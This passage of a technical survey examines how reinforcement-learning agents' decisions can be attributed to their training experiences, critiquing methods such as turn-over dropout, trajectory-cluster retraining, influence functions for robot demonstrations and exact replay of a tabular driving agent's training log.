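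Suppose one of the 20 blocks has learned actions that make the robot fall. About half of the flipped masks switch that block off, so deleting any of about 60 groups would appear to repair the agent. The procedure would attribute the falls to whichever of these groups had the best score, although the block might have learned its behaviour from a different group or started from unlucky weights.

To rule this out, one could draw 125 new random masks that belong to no group, measure the return of each half, and keep the best. If this improved the agent as much as the original procedure did, the repair would not depend on what the masks encode. The two sets of halves should be very similar, because a flipped half differs from any other random half mainly in that one group out of 125 never trained it directly. Hiraoka and colleagues report no such control, so the experiment shows that many failing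 agents contain a better sub-network but does not establish that a harmful experience caused the failure.

A separate problem is that a half may score highest partly by chance, because its test episodes had easy starting positions or lucky random actions. Its measured return then overstates how well it would usually do. Choosing the half with one set of episodes and reporting its return on another avoids this bias. The published algorithm lists evaluating the repaired policy as a separate step, but the paper does not specify whether that step uses new episodes.

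How inflated the selected return is depends on how many steps each half ran for. The procedure measures about 4,650 returns over a 300-epoch run. If the 3 million extra steps cover all of them, each return is measured over about 650 steps, less than one full episode of 1,000. If they cover only the last round of measurements, each of the 300 halves ran for about 10,000 steps, or ten full episodes, and the selected return would be much less inflated.

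Reporting the two worst runs out of ten has a similar effect. A run can be among the worst partly because its test episodes went badly by chance, so measuring it again would tend to give a better result even without any repair. Hiraoka and colleagues also plot all ten runs, which avoids this problem, but the improvements they quote come from the two worst.

The experiments tested whether the scores of different groups move together by calculating the correlation between each pair of groups' scores across the ten runs, then averaging these correlations. For the return and the value error, the average soon approached zero. This would happen if each mask captured the influence of its own group, but also if the scores were only independent noise.

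Repeating this analysis in Hopper with lower dropout rates made the scores for the return more correlated. This may have little to do with the experiences themselves. At a rate of 0.05, a flipped mask keeps only one of 20 blocks on average, and about 36% of flipped masks keep none. Almost every deletion will then appear to lower the return sharply whenever the whole agent does well, so the scores rise and fall together.

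### Planted transitions with false rewards

A test with planted errors comes closer to having a known answer. Hiraoka and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks from DM Control, another collection of simulations, which includes running, hopping, swimming and turning an object with a finger. Halfway through training, they gave each agent 5,000 transitions in which they had multiplied the reward by $-100$, so a reward of 0.5 became $-50$ and more successful behaviour appeared worse.

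The planted transitions had a strong self-influence on the Q-function in every task except humanoid-run. This is a success for the method, but DM Control rewards lie between 0 and 1, so simply searching the buffer for negative rewards would also have found the altered transitions. Humanoid-run may be an exception because multiplying a reward of zero by $-100$ leaves it unchanged. The task is difficult, and if the agent was earning almost nothing halfway through training, most of the planted transitions may have been ordinary ones.

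For the value error, however, the method scored the false rewards as helpful, because deleting the planted group made the estimates less accurate. Some other experiences began to look harmful after the agents had received the planted transitions. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the planted transitions interfered with learning from those experiences.

The way the blocks share predictions may explain the helpful score. Suppose the true value of a state is 1 and the network averages its 20 blocks. Training on the planted group lowers that group's ten blocks to $-9$. Every other group trains five of those blocks and five of the remaining ones, so its average stays at 1 only if the remaining blocks rise to 11.

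| Part of the network | Estimated value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Masked half, trained on the planted group | $-9$ | 10 |
| Flipped half | 11 | 10 |
| Whole network | 1 | 0 |

In this example, the flipped half has learned to compensate for the planted group, and that compensation remains when the group's own blocks are switched off. The method would therefore estimate that deleting the group raises the error from 0 to 10, whereas an agent retrained without the planted transitions would value the state correctly at 1. Nobody has tested whether this happened in the experiments, but retraining one agent without the planted group would show whether the score had the wrong sign.

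The repair procedure in this test selects the half with the smallest value error, so it would not normally delete a group whose deletion increases that error. The repair still clearly reduced the error in six of the eight tasks, all except humanoid-run and humanoid-stand. Where the planted group scored as helpful, the improvement must have come from switching off the blocks of some other group. This is consistent with choosing among many halves being enough to find a better one, though interference with other experiences, as Hiraoka and colleagues propose, could also contribute.

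Repair also raised the returns, particularly in fish-swim. But Hiraoka and colleagues say the planted transitions can be identified by their strong self-influence and their helpful effect on the value error, and do not list a harmful effect on the return among these signs. They therefore do not show that the repair removed the false transitions in the one experiment where they knew which ones were false.

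### The effect of the masks on the agent

The most serious limitation that Hiraoka and colleagues state, for explaining an agent's behavior, is that the masks change the agent. The two Hopper agents with returns of about 1,000 may have failed because of an experience, because of an unlucky run, or because each group of experiences could train only half of the network. In the last case, choosing a good half would repair a fault that the method caused.

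Training ordinary agents with the same algorithm and number of blocks but no masks would show how often they fail in Hopper. If they rarely fell to 1,000, the masks would be the likely cause of the failures. If they failed as often as the masked agents, the repair would address a problem that ordinary agents also have, but the scores would still describe the masked agents, which would have collected different data and learned from it differently.

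Hiraoka and colleagues suggest methods that leave training unchanged for future work, and Hu and colleagues later developed one for PPO. For agents with a replay buffer, a developer could still use PIToD by training with masks from the start and deploying the masked agent. The scores would then at least describe the agent in use, and if the developer only wanted a higher return, it would matter little why a particular half worked better. Deciding which records to delete from the buffer before training another agent would require much stronger evidence, because the planted false rewards would have looked like useful data by the value-error score.

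## Attributing an offline agent's decisions to groups of recorded trajectories

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) attributes an offline agent's decisions to its training data by retraining the agent without particular groups of experiences, which the turn-over dropout experiments never did. Because the dataset is fixed, removing part of it doesn't change the rest. The original agent also learned without acting, so passive learning doesn't confound the comparison. To limit computation, the method removes whole clusters of similar trajectories.

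### Five steps from a dataset to an attribution

Ideally, one would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes a decision. Even 60 trajectories have more than $10^{18}$ possible subsets, so Deshmukh and colleagues approximate the search:

1. A sequence model, a neural network trained on series of observations, actions and rewards, reads each trajectory. The average of its outputs is the trajectory's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it.
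2. A clustering algorithm called X-means groups trajectories with similar embeddings and chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. The program adds up the embeddings of all the trajectories and rescales the sum to get one embedding for the whole dataset. It does the same for the dataset without each cluster.
4. For each cluster, a new agent trains from scratch on the remaining data, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights as the original.
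5. Given a state, the program compares each new agent's action with the original agent's. The clusters whose removal changes the action most are the candidates. Among them, it picks the one whose removal moves the dataset's embedding least.

The last step replaces the search for the smallest set. When actions are discrete, such as moves in a grid, several removals often tie for the largest change, and the distance between datasets breaks the tie. Exact ties almost never occur with continuous actions, such as those of a simulated robot, so the distance has almost no effect there.

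### One decision in a grid world

The simplest test environment is a grid with walls, lava and several goals. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, -1 for falling into lava and -0.1 for every other step. Deshmukh and colleagues collected 60 trajectories from other agents and grouped them into ten clusters, including one in which agents fall into lava and one in which they reach a goal through the middle of the grid.

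In cell (1,1), the agent trained on all 60 trajectories moves right. To explain this, the program checks which of the ten retrained agents would choose a different action there. Suppose three would, one trained without cluster 3, one without cluster 4 and one without cluster 6. In the published results, removing these clusters shifts the dataset's embedding by 0.0111, 0.0042 and 0.0005 respectively, so the program would attribute the decision to cluster 6, which has the smallest shift. It would then display the three trajectories in cluster 6 that best match the situation.

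In the published example, one of the three trajectories passes through (1,1) and the other two are farther away. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that distant experiences can influence a decision, which is plausible because the value of moving right depends on what lies further along. But the agent was retrained without the whole cluster, so the two distant trajectories may appear in the explanation only because they share a cluster with the one that matters. Removing each trajectory separately and retraining would settle this, and would take very little computation in a grid world.

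A reproduction by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found that all four actions tied at (1,1) after the removal. The retrained agent no longer favored going right, but it didn't favor any other direction either, so its move depended on how the program breaks ties.

### When every removal changes almost everything

Deshmukh and colleagues also ran tests in two larger environments. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine fights enemies and has to surface for oxygen, they cut 717 trajectories into pieces of 30 steps and obtained 8 clusters. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they cut 1,000 trajectories into pieces of 25 steps and obtained 10 clusters. An appendix covers Breakout, another Atari game, where they obtained 11 clusters.

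Removing a cluster in the grid world changed the action in between 2% and 14% of states, and the program attributed every decision to one of three clusters. In Seaquest, removing any cluster changed about 90% of the actions. Four of the eight clusters illustrate what follows from that:

| Cluster removed | Actions changed | Distance between datasets | Value estimate (86.0 with all data) | Share of decisions attributed |
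|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, submarine bursts | 93% | 0.20 | 87.3 | 31% |
| 7, fighting with head out | 92% | 0.31 | 89.2 | 26% |
| 0 | 92% | 0.48 | 50.9 | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.90 | 3.0 | 3% |

Nearly every cluster is a candidate for nearly every decision, so the attributions mostly follow the distance between datasets. Cluster 3 has the smallest share of the eight, although the agent trained without it predicts almost no reward. The shares don't quite follow the published rule. If the program only checks whether two actions are the same, cluster 5 should get about 93% of the decisions, because removing it changes that many and it is the closest by dataset distance. A graded distance between actions might explain the difference.

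Changes this widespread may have little to do with the missing data. Removing even a little data changes every random training batch, and small differences can grow until two agents disagree in most states. Different starting weights alone had this effect on the paired Atari networks of Ostrovski and colleagues. Deshmukh and colleagues give their agents the same starting weights, which removes only one source of chance variation. One control would be to retrain several agents on the complete dataset with different random seeds and count how many actions change. Another would be to remove random groups of trajectories of the same size as each cluster. Deshmukh and colleagues report neither, so it is unknown how much of the 90% in Seaquest comes from the removed behaviour.

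The paper offers two pieces of supporting evidence. The first is that the original agent gives low values to the actions that retrained agents choose instead of its own. This is almost guaranteed, because the original agent was trained to choose the actions it values most. The second is that Seaquest attributions look similar when the agents are trained with a different algorithm, discrete BCQ. But the attributions depend largely on the distances between datasets, which are the same whichever algorithm is used. The paper also reports identical proportions of changed actions for both algorithms, to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

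### The human study and two reproductions

In a study, ten people who fully understood the grid world chose the trajectory that best explained an agent's action. 70% of the time, they chose one to which the method had attributed the action. In a second task, they marked every trajectory they considered relevant. On average, nine of the ten marked one of the attributed trajectories, but they often considered another attributed trajectory no more relevant than a random one.

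Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the remaining 30% in the first task as people failing to identify what influenced the agent. This assumes the method was right, but the study can't show whether the people or the method were wrong when they disagreed. Their agreement in other cases may only mean that both favour trajectories that look relevant.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had partial code for the grid world and built the other environments from scratch, including Breakout and another Atari game, Q*Bert. They tested four claims:

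| Claim | Original evidence | Finding of Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state | Value estimates with and without each cluster | Partly supported |
| Trajectories in a cluster share a high-level behaviour | Pictures of example clusters | Partly supported, after tests with other encoders and clustering algorithms |
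| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Individual examples | Partly supported, with a new quantitative measure |
| People can identify the attributed trajectories | A study of 10 people | Not supported, after a study of 20 people |

The original figures count against a general version of the first claim. According to the text, the agent trained on all the data matches or exceeds the others, but removing a group of trajectories raised the value estimate in two cases in Seaquest, three in HalfCheetah and two in Breakout. These estimates are also the agents' own predictions, not the returns they earned. An agent that has never seen a submarine burst may expect a higher score because it doesn't know about the danger.

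A second group, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), was more favourable in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They rebuilt Seaquest and HalfCheetah, tried a different way of clustering, and ranked the trajectories within each cluster. They conclude that the method is effective, but participants in their larger study found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments. Explanations would be most useful in those environments, since anyone can work out a grid-world decision by looking at the grid.

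### What retraining adds and what clustering hides

Retraining captures indirect effects that estimates using less compute miss, such as when a record changes one bootstrapped target, which then changes another. It doesn't require a Hessian or the assumption that changes are small. It also leaves the original agent unchanged, whereas turn-over dropout requires masks during training. Removing a whole cluster helps when trajectories are near-copies, because removing them one at a time can show little effect while the other copies remain. Ten clusters require only ten extra training runs.

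Attributing decisions to clusters gives a coarser answer than attributing them to single trajectories. If a cluster contains both a helpful behaviour and a harmful one, their effects may cancel when the cluster is removed. The clusters also depend on which features the sequence model captures. An encoder trained to predict movement might group two similar runs even if one ended in a crash, while a different encoder might separate them. Each choice of encoder produces a different set of removals, and there is no correct set to compare them with. Later work has tried smaller units, other measures of behaviour, and ways to avoid retraining.

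### Behaviours within a trajectory

One trajectory often contains several behaviours, so *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides trajectories where the behaviour changes. A network compresses each stretch of states and actions into one of 16 codes for a small grid world, or one of 128 for HalfCheetah and Seaquest, and learns to predict the following states from these codes. A second algorithm groups codes that often follow one another or have similar representations. (The printed formula links codes more strongly when they are further apart, the opposite of what the text describes.) This produced 12 groups in the grid world and 10 in each of the other environments, representing behaviours such as "filling oxygen" and "moving left".

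To explain an action, Rishav and colleagues train a separate imitation model on the segments of each behaviour and attribute the action to the behaviour whose model would act most like the agent. They never retrain an agent without a behaviour's segments, so the method measures how closely the action resembles each behaviour, not how much that behaviour influenced the agent.

When an agent learns from mistakes, the trajectories that influence its decision can differ sharply from those that a comparison of actions would identify. In one of the grid-world examples from Deshmukh and colleagues, the agent moves down in cell (3,5), and the method attributes this to a trajectory that ends in lava. Records of falling into lava can teach an agent to go the other way. A model that imitates those records would walk into the lava, so comparing its actions with the agent's would not reveal that the records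 contributed to the agent's caution.

Rishav and colleagues report high accuracy for their attributions but give no figure, and they have no known correct answers to check against. They also tuned the grouping to produce clusters that people could interpret, so the clear labels are partly a result of that choice. Even so, three of the ten Seaquest behaviours are labelled "exploration variety", which explains little.

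### Agents with more than one objective

Removing a behaviour from the training data can help one objective and hurt another. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) measures this for agents that balance two objectives according to a user's preference, such as equal weight on speed and saving energy. It records 25 episodes of a trained expert for each preference, cuts them into 20-step segments, and clusters the segments. It then trains a small policy to copy the expert from all the segments and, for each cluster, another policy from only the segments outside that cluster.

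For objective $i$, let $\Delta R^i$ be the fraction of the return lost when a cluster is removed. The score for a cluster is

$$\big|\,w_1\,\Delta R^1-w_2\,\Delta R^2\,\big|,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the user's weights. It is high when the removal shifts the balance between the objectives and low when both suffer in proportion. (The printed formula repeats $\Delta R^1$ in place of $\Delta R^2$, and the scores reported for HalfCheetah leave out the weights.)

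With equal weights on speed and saving energy in HalfCheetah, removing one cluster raised the return for speed from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the return for saving energy from 2,129 to 1,813. This fits the video frames from that cluster, which show the robot taking small, slow hops. Removing a cluster of faster strides had the opposite effect. The paper's discussion reverses the first result and describes the slow cluster as the source of the speed.

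The largest change was in a four-legged robot whose two objectives were distance along each of two axes. Removing one cluster of segments cut the distance along the preferred axis from 2,385 to 939. The copy trained on all the segments came within 2% of the expert on that objective, so the drop is far too large to be a copying error.

Other results are less certain. In a swimming task, the copy trained on all the data earned 69.8 on the first objective at one preference, while the expert earned 51.3. This difference of 18.5 is almost as large as the biggest effect of removing a cluster, since removals changed the copy's return by between 3.5 and 19.5. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that the copies can differ from the expert, but they report no repeated runs that would show how much two copies differ by chance.

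The data in these experiments record the expert's behaviour after training. The scores therefore show which behaviours a copy needs to perform like the expert, but they cannot identify the experiences from which the expert learned those behaviours.

### A learned score for each transition

Scoring individual transitions by retraining would require one training run per transition, as with any leave-one-out calculation. Abolfazli, Palmer and Kudenko (2022), in *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network to give every transition a score between 0 and 1. They wanted to reuse data from one environment in a slightly different one. The source dataset had a million transitions from a simulated robot, and the target dataset had 10,000 from the same kind of robot with different torso mass and friction.

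The scoring network scores transitions in batches of 200 and is trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is higher when the batch resembles the target data, as measured by the inverse of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The method drops transitions that score below 0.1 and trains an ordinary offline agent on the rest.

Abolfazli and colleagues tested two versions on Hopper and Walker2d. The version that compared only states earned higher returns than three established offline algorithms in all the altered environments. The version that also compared actions and next states did worse than the best of those algorithms.

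Removing high-scoring transitions from the training data clearly lowered the return, while removing low-scoring ones helped. Retraining the agent this way does test whether the ranking is useful, but the test covers only one altered version of Walker2d, with one random seed for the test environment, and the results are for the best policy saved during each run.

A high score means that a transition looks like the target data. The network gets no feedback on how well an agent trained on that transition performs, so a redundant transition can score as highly as an essential one. These scores can help choose a training set with little computation, but they don't identify which transitions led to a particular decision.

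### Tracing a robot's failures to its demonstrations

Influence functions can estimate how a single recording affects performance without a retraining run for each recording. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) applies them to robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, using a method first published as *CUPID* (2025). The training is supervised, so each recorded action is a fixed target, whereas bootstrapped targets move during training. Influence is still measured on the return, because a robot that predicts individual actions well can fail once its own small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations.

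The method first lets the trained robot attempt the task a number of times, and gives each attempt $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success or $-1$ for failure. The influence of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

$$\frac1H\,\mathbb E_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,S(\xi,\tau)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $S(\xi,\tau)$ adds up one effect for every pairing of a demonstrated step with a step of the attempt. Each effect is the first-order change in the log-probability of the robot's action at that step of the attempt when the demonstrated step gains weight in training. It comes from the inverse-Hessian formula, with approximations that make it affordable for a large network. A demonstration gains credit for encouraging the actions in successful attempts and loses it for encouraging those in failures. If its summed effects, after division by $H$, are 3 in one success and 5 in one failure, its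 influence is $(3-5)/2=-1$, so it does more harm than good.

The formula works because the gradient of an expected return equals an average of returns multiplied by gradients of log-probabilities. The environment's dynamics affect which attempts occur but not the gradients of their log-probabilities, so the formula doesn't require a model of the dynamics.

Agia tested the scores by removing low-ranked demonstrations, or adding high-ranked ones from a reserve, and retraining. On three tasks with a real robot arm, each dataset had 120 to 160 demonstrations, and the ranking used 25 attempts:

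- In a task of pulling a book from a shelf, the background colour in the training data was correlated with the direction of the pull, and the robot relied on the colour. Curating the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84%, or from 11 to 21 successes in 25 trials.
- In a task of tucking a bin under a shelf, two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the others picked it up. After a hidden change to the bin's weight distribution, sliding stopped working and the robot always failed. After curation it succeeded in 84 to 88% of trials.
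- In a rope-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, curation improved the success rate by 38% on average.

The result for the bin is hard to explain from the formula. If every attempt fails, all the returns are $-1$, and the effects on log-probabilities average out to zero over the robot's own actions, so the exact influence of every demonstration is zero. The useful ranking probably came from the approximations the method needs for this kind of policy, which happened to link the failed slides to the demonstrations of sliding. The experiment is good evidence that the scores can identify a harmful strategy, but it does not confirm that they estimate the change in return.

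Not every dataset benefits from curation. In simulation, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance at lifting an object, but removing almost any demonstration made a robot worse at fitting a square nut onto a peg. The rankings stabilized after 25 to 50 attempts for these tasks, and after 50 to 100 for a harder one with two arms. Computing them takes about as much computation as training the policy once. The rankings also add up individual effects, so, as Agia notes, they leave out how demonstrations interact, which matters more as more demonstrations are removed or added.

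## Replaying a complete training log with bad experiences removed

When researchers retrain an agent without a cluster of trajectories, part of the change may come from chance variation between training runs. *D'BEAST* avoids this problem by using an agent small enough that its training can be replayed exactly, a simulated driver whose Q-function is a table with one entry for each state-action pair. The paper examines whether the driver's decisions depend on its bad experiences, meaning recorded steps on which something went wrong, such as leaving the road. It also examines how much of the effect comes from the event and how much from the penalty attached to it.

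### How the replay works

The driver follows fixed routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds it picks one of nine actions, each combining a steering direction (left, straight or right) with throttle, coasting or braking. Its state consists of seven coarse features, including speed and the gap to an object ahead. It receives a reward for each metre of progress and a bonus of 50 for reaching the goal. Leaving the road brings a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. Minor hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane or failing to yield to a pedestrian, bring a penalty of 1 each and make up most of the bad experiences.

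After each step, the driver updates one table entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big],\qquad \alpha=n^{-0.6}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of updates to that entry so far, including this one. If the step ends the episode, the target is $r$ alone. The log records each transition with its step size and any bad event.

A replay starts from the same initial table and applies the logged updates in the same order with the same step sizes, but recomputes each target from the replayed table. An edit to the log can therefore change later updates through bootstrapping, an effect that turn-over dropout can miss. Replaying the unedited log reproduces the trained table, so any difference after an edit comes from the edit.

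The skip replay leaves out the updates for bad experiences. The no-penalty replay keeps those updates but removes the event's penalty from the reward. Leaving the road still ends the episode, so the driver loses the progress it could have made but doesn't receive the extra penalty of 100.

Even an exact replay requires choosing whether to keep the logged step sizes or recompute them. The first update to an entry has a step size of 1, which overwrites the initial value, and the second has a step size of about 0.66. If the replay skips the first update and keeps the logged step size for the second, the entry retains about a third of its initial value. An agent that had never made the first update would have used a step size of 1 for the second and retained none of the initial value.

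### Results on six driving tasks

The driver learned six tasks in turn, starting each with the table from the previous one and getting some demonstrations from a rule-based teacher. The full task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The researchers tested each table from 40 starting positions not used in training and counted how often it reached the goal:

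| Task | Share of updates edited | Trained agent | Skip replay | No-penalty replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task (last 1,200 episodes) | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Removing bad experiences made almost no difference on the straight road, the turn and the parked vehicle. Each replay removes them only from the current stage, so from the second task onwards the starting table may already contain what the agent needs to learn.

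The content of the edited records may not fully explain the large fall from 33 to zero on the full task. The researchers did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. Many choices were also close, with a median gap of only 0.009 between the two best actions, so many kinds of edit might have changed the driver's behaviour. However, the turn and parked-vehicle stages had the largest shares of edited updates and showed almost no effect, so the number of edits probably does not fully explain the fall either.

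Passive learning may also contribute, because if an edit to the log makes a bad action look attractive, the agent can't try that action and learn from failing. A retrained driver would have explored differently, and the teacher would have intervened at different moments. Replaying the log leaves out this part of an experience's influence, which Liu and colleagues call the sampling effect. The researchers also trained each stage only once, so the 40 starts test one table, not 40 independent agents.

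### Why removing only the penalty can do more harm

The no-penalty replay did much worse than the skip replay on the loop and with the pedestrian. Without its penalty, a bad experience can look like a good one. Suppose the reward for driving on past a pedestrian is 0.5 for the distance gained, minus 0.1 for the time taken and a penalty of 1, for a total of -0.6. Braking has a better immediate reward, -0.1. Without the penalty, the reward for driving on is 0.4, and each record of failing to yield makes the driver more likely to do it again. If the replay skips those records, the value of driving on depends only on the remaining updates.

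Skipping can do more harm when an untried action looks attractive. This happened in CliffWalking, a small grid problem in which a fall from a cliff sends the agent back to the start. Moving right from the start leads straight off the cliff. The trained agent valued this move at -109, but the skip replay left it at its initial value of 0. Every ordinary step has a negative reward, so 0 was higher than the value of any alternative, and the agent kept walking off the cliff until time ran out. The no-penalty replay kept the information that a fall leads back to the start, and its agent moved up instead.

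A penalised experience can therefore help an agent behave well. *D'BEAST* points out that the sign of an experience's reward does not determine the sign of its influence.

### Tracing a single decision

To explain individual decisions, the researchers took starts from which the trained agent reached the goal but one of the replays failed. They looked at the failing driver's last ten decisions, which covered two seconds, and found the last one where the trained agent would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal changed the trained agent's choice in that state. If the failing driver came from the no-penalty replay, they removed only the penalties. The search covered only bad experiences in that state and in the states the two actions led to, so a smaller group might exist elsewhere.

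This produced 47 distinct decisions. For all 47, the search found a group whose removal changed the choice, and for 46 it found one whose removal made the trained agent switch to the failing driver's action. The median group size was one. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier bad experiences with that action in the same state. In another 15, the bad experiences were in the state that the action led to, so they affected the decision through bootstrapped targets.

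Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the choice. This is a weak test for a table, because most entries have little or no effect on any particular decision. The researchers also removed ordinary experiences of the failing action in the same state, which changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences. That test may also be too easy, because removing good records of an action would usually make it look worse. A harder test would remove good records of the action the agent preferred.

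Some of the decisions were based on little training. In five, the agent had never updated the value of the action it chose, and four were exact ties that the program settled by a fixed order of actions. Most of the states were off the trained agent's usual path. It had passed through the relevant state in only 38 of 140 successful drives. The explanations therefore mostly concern what the agent would do in the failing driver's position.

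To test whether these decisions affected the outcome, the researchers let a failing driver reach the chosen state and then handed control to the trained agent. The agent reached the goal in three of nine valid tests. In the other six, the handover came one to four steps before the car left the road, too late for the agent to recover. With the explaining experiences removed, the agent failed in all nine tests.

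### Example E: one crash and its penalty

In one of the 47 decisions, the skip replay's driver went straight with the throttle on and soon left the road. The trained agent would have steered left and braked. The search traced the trained agent's preference to a single record, E, from training episode 435. In that episode, the agent had gone straight with the throttle on in the same state and left the road, which lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53.

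If one update caused that whole fall, its step size was about 0.064, which an entry reaches after nearly 100 updates. Many other records must therefore have kept the action's value high. This may be because the seven coarse features can map different positions on the road to the same state, including some where going straight is safe.

The researchers measured the agent's preference as the value of left-and-brake minus the value of straight-and-throttle:

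| Treatment of E | Margin | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 6.14 | Left and brake |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | Left and brake |
| Skipped | -1.49 | Straight and throttle |

Keeping E without its penalty raises the margin by $0.48-(-1.49)=1.97$. This increase comes from the step's ordinary reward and the end of the episode, which cuts off all future progress. Restoring the penalty adds another $6.14-0.48=5.66$, or 74% of the total difference of 7.63. However, the agent would still have steered left and braked if leaving the road had only ended the episode, with no penalty.

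### Using the table to check estimators

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should check an influence estimator only against a reference that defines influence the same way. The replay provides such a reference for fixed-data removal in table-based Q-learning. It is also fast. At a million updates a second, replaying the last 1,200 episodes would take about a third of a second, so testing each of the 75,614 bad experiences separately would take about seven hours.

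Replaying a complete training log could provide a direct check of turn-over dropout, which has not yet had one. A table would replace each block of the network. Replaying the log with these masked tables and without one group of experiences would show how much of that group's influence the half selected by the flipped mask misses.

Removing a single table update is an easy test for first-order methods. Reducing the update's weight changes its table entry in proportion, and later updates pass that change on in proportion, as long as the best next action in each target stays the same. A derivative then exactly predicts the effect of removing the update. The prediction can be wrong if a best action changes or if the edit removes several related updates together.

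Influence is harder to estimate in a network than in a table because one update can change the values of many states, and a change in the weights also alters the gradients of later updates. An estimator could therefore pass the test on the table and still fail on a network, though a failure on the table may well recur on networks. These differences also mean that the median group size of one may not hold for deep agents.

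### What exact replay of a network would need

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) defined the same kind of replay for supervised networks in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. Training starts from the same weights and repeats the same steps without one item. This requires a complete training run for each item, so they developed an estimator.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, replayed the training of a language model with 2.8 billion parameters after removing 5% of the records. The result matched a separate run of the same edited procedure bit for bit. This required the same hardware and software, a copy of the weights and optimiser state saved before the first deleted record, and a log of the example order, random seeds, learning rates and points at which the optimiser updated the weights. Deleted records left empty slots in their batches. In a smaller model, closing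 those gaps produced different weights, so the model obtained by removing records can depend on how the gaps are handled.

Replaying the larger model's training took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Starting from a later checkpoint saves time when the deleted records come late in training, but deleting even one record at a random position requires repeating about half the run on average.

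For an agent with a replay buffer, the log would also have to include the transitions, the contents of every batch, the target network's update schedule and any random draws used in computing targets. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained identical weights from separate runs of deep Q-learning by controlling randomness in the graphics processor, starting weights, batches, exploration and environment. Replaying a fixed log would not require controlling randomness in exploration or the environment, because the log already contains their results.

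A network would still be sensitive to small changes even if its training could be repeated exactly. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all random variation from training and found that changing a single weight early on reliably made two otherwise identical networks diverge. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, replaced one row of one training batch in a small language model and repeated the experiment with eight seeds. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one in its place. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect that difference, but the distance between the altered and original models' weights was 44% of the distance between models trained with different seeds.

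Removing almost any early record from a Q-network's log might produce a noticeably different agent, which would then learn from data the original agent had collected. Comparing the result with replays that omit randomly chosen records would show how much of the change was specific to the removed record.

Estimators can closely predict the results of exact replay in some supervised settings. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixed the starting weights and data order, then differentiated through the whole training run. When random 1% subsets of the training data were removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model.

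Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied the method to language models learning arithmetic from scratch. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 over 100-step windows, but only about 0.2 over a full run of a smaller model. Rankings of individual blocks of text also did not hold in runs with different seeds. Exact replay may therefore be most useful for a deep agent over short stretches from a saved checkpoint, repeated with several seeds.

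## Attribution when each round collects new data

On-policy training works in rounds and keeps no long-lived store of experience. In each round, the current policy samples new rollouts, and the algorithm takes some gradient steps on them and then discards them. The updated policy samples the next set. A rollout is a trajectory sampled for training, which for a language model is one generated response to a prompt. In the control tasks of Hu and colleagues, the algorithm usually collected 2,048 transitions per round and passed through them ten times in batches of 64, so each transition was used in ten of the round's 320 updates.

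### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The size of that difference is the advantage, $\hat A$, which PPO estimates with the help of a critic. For each recorded action, the algorithm increases

$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)},$$

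where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), maximising $\rho\hat A$ without a limit would change the policy too much in one round. With $\epsilon=0.2$, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. A record can therefore lose its direct effect partway through its only round.

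Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. In language-model training, the critic is typically as large as the policy itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

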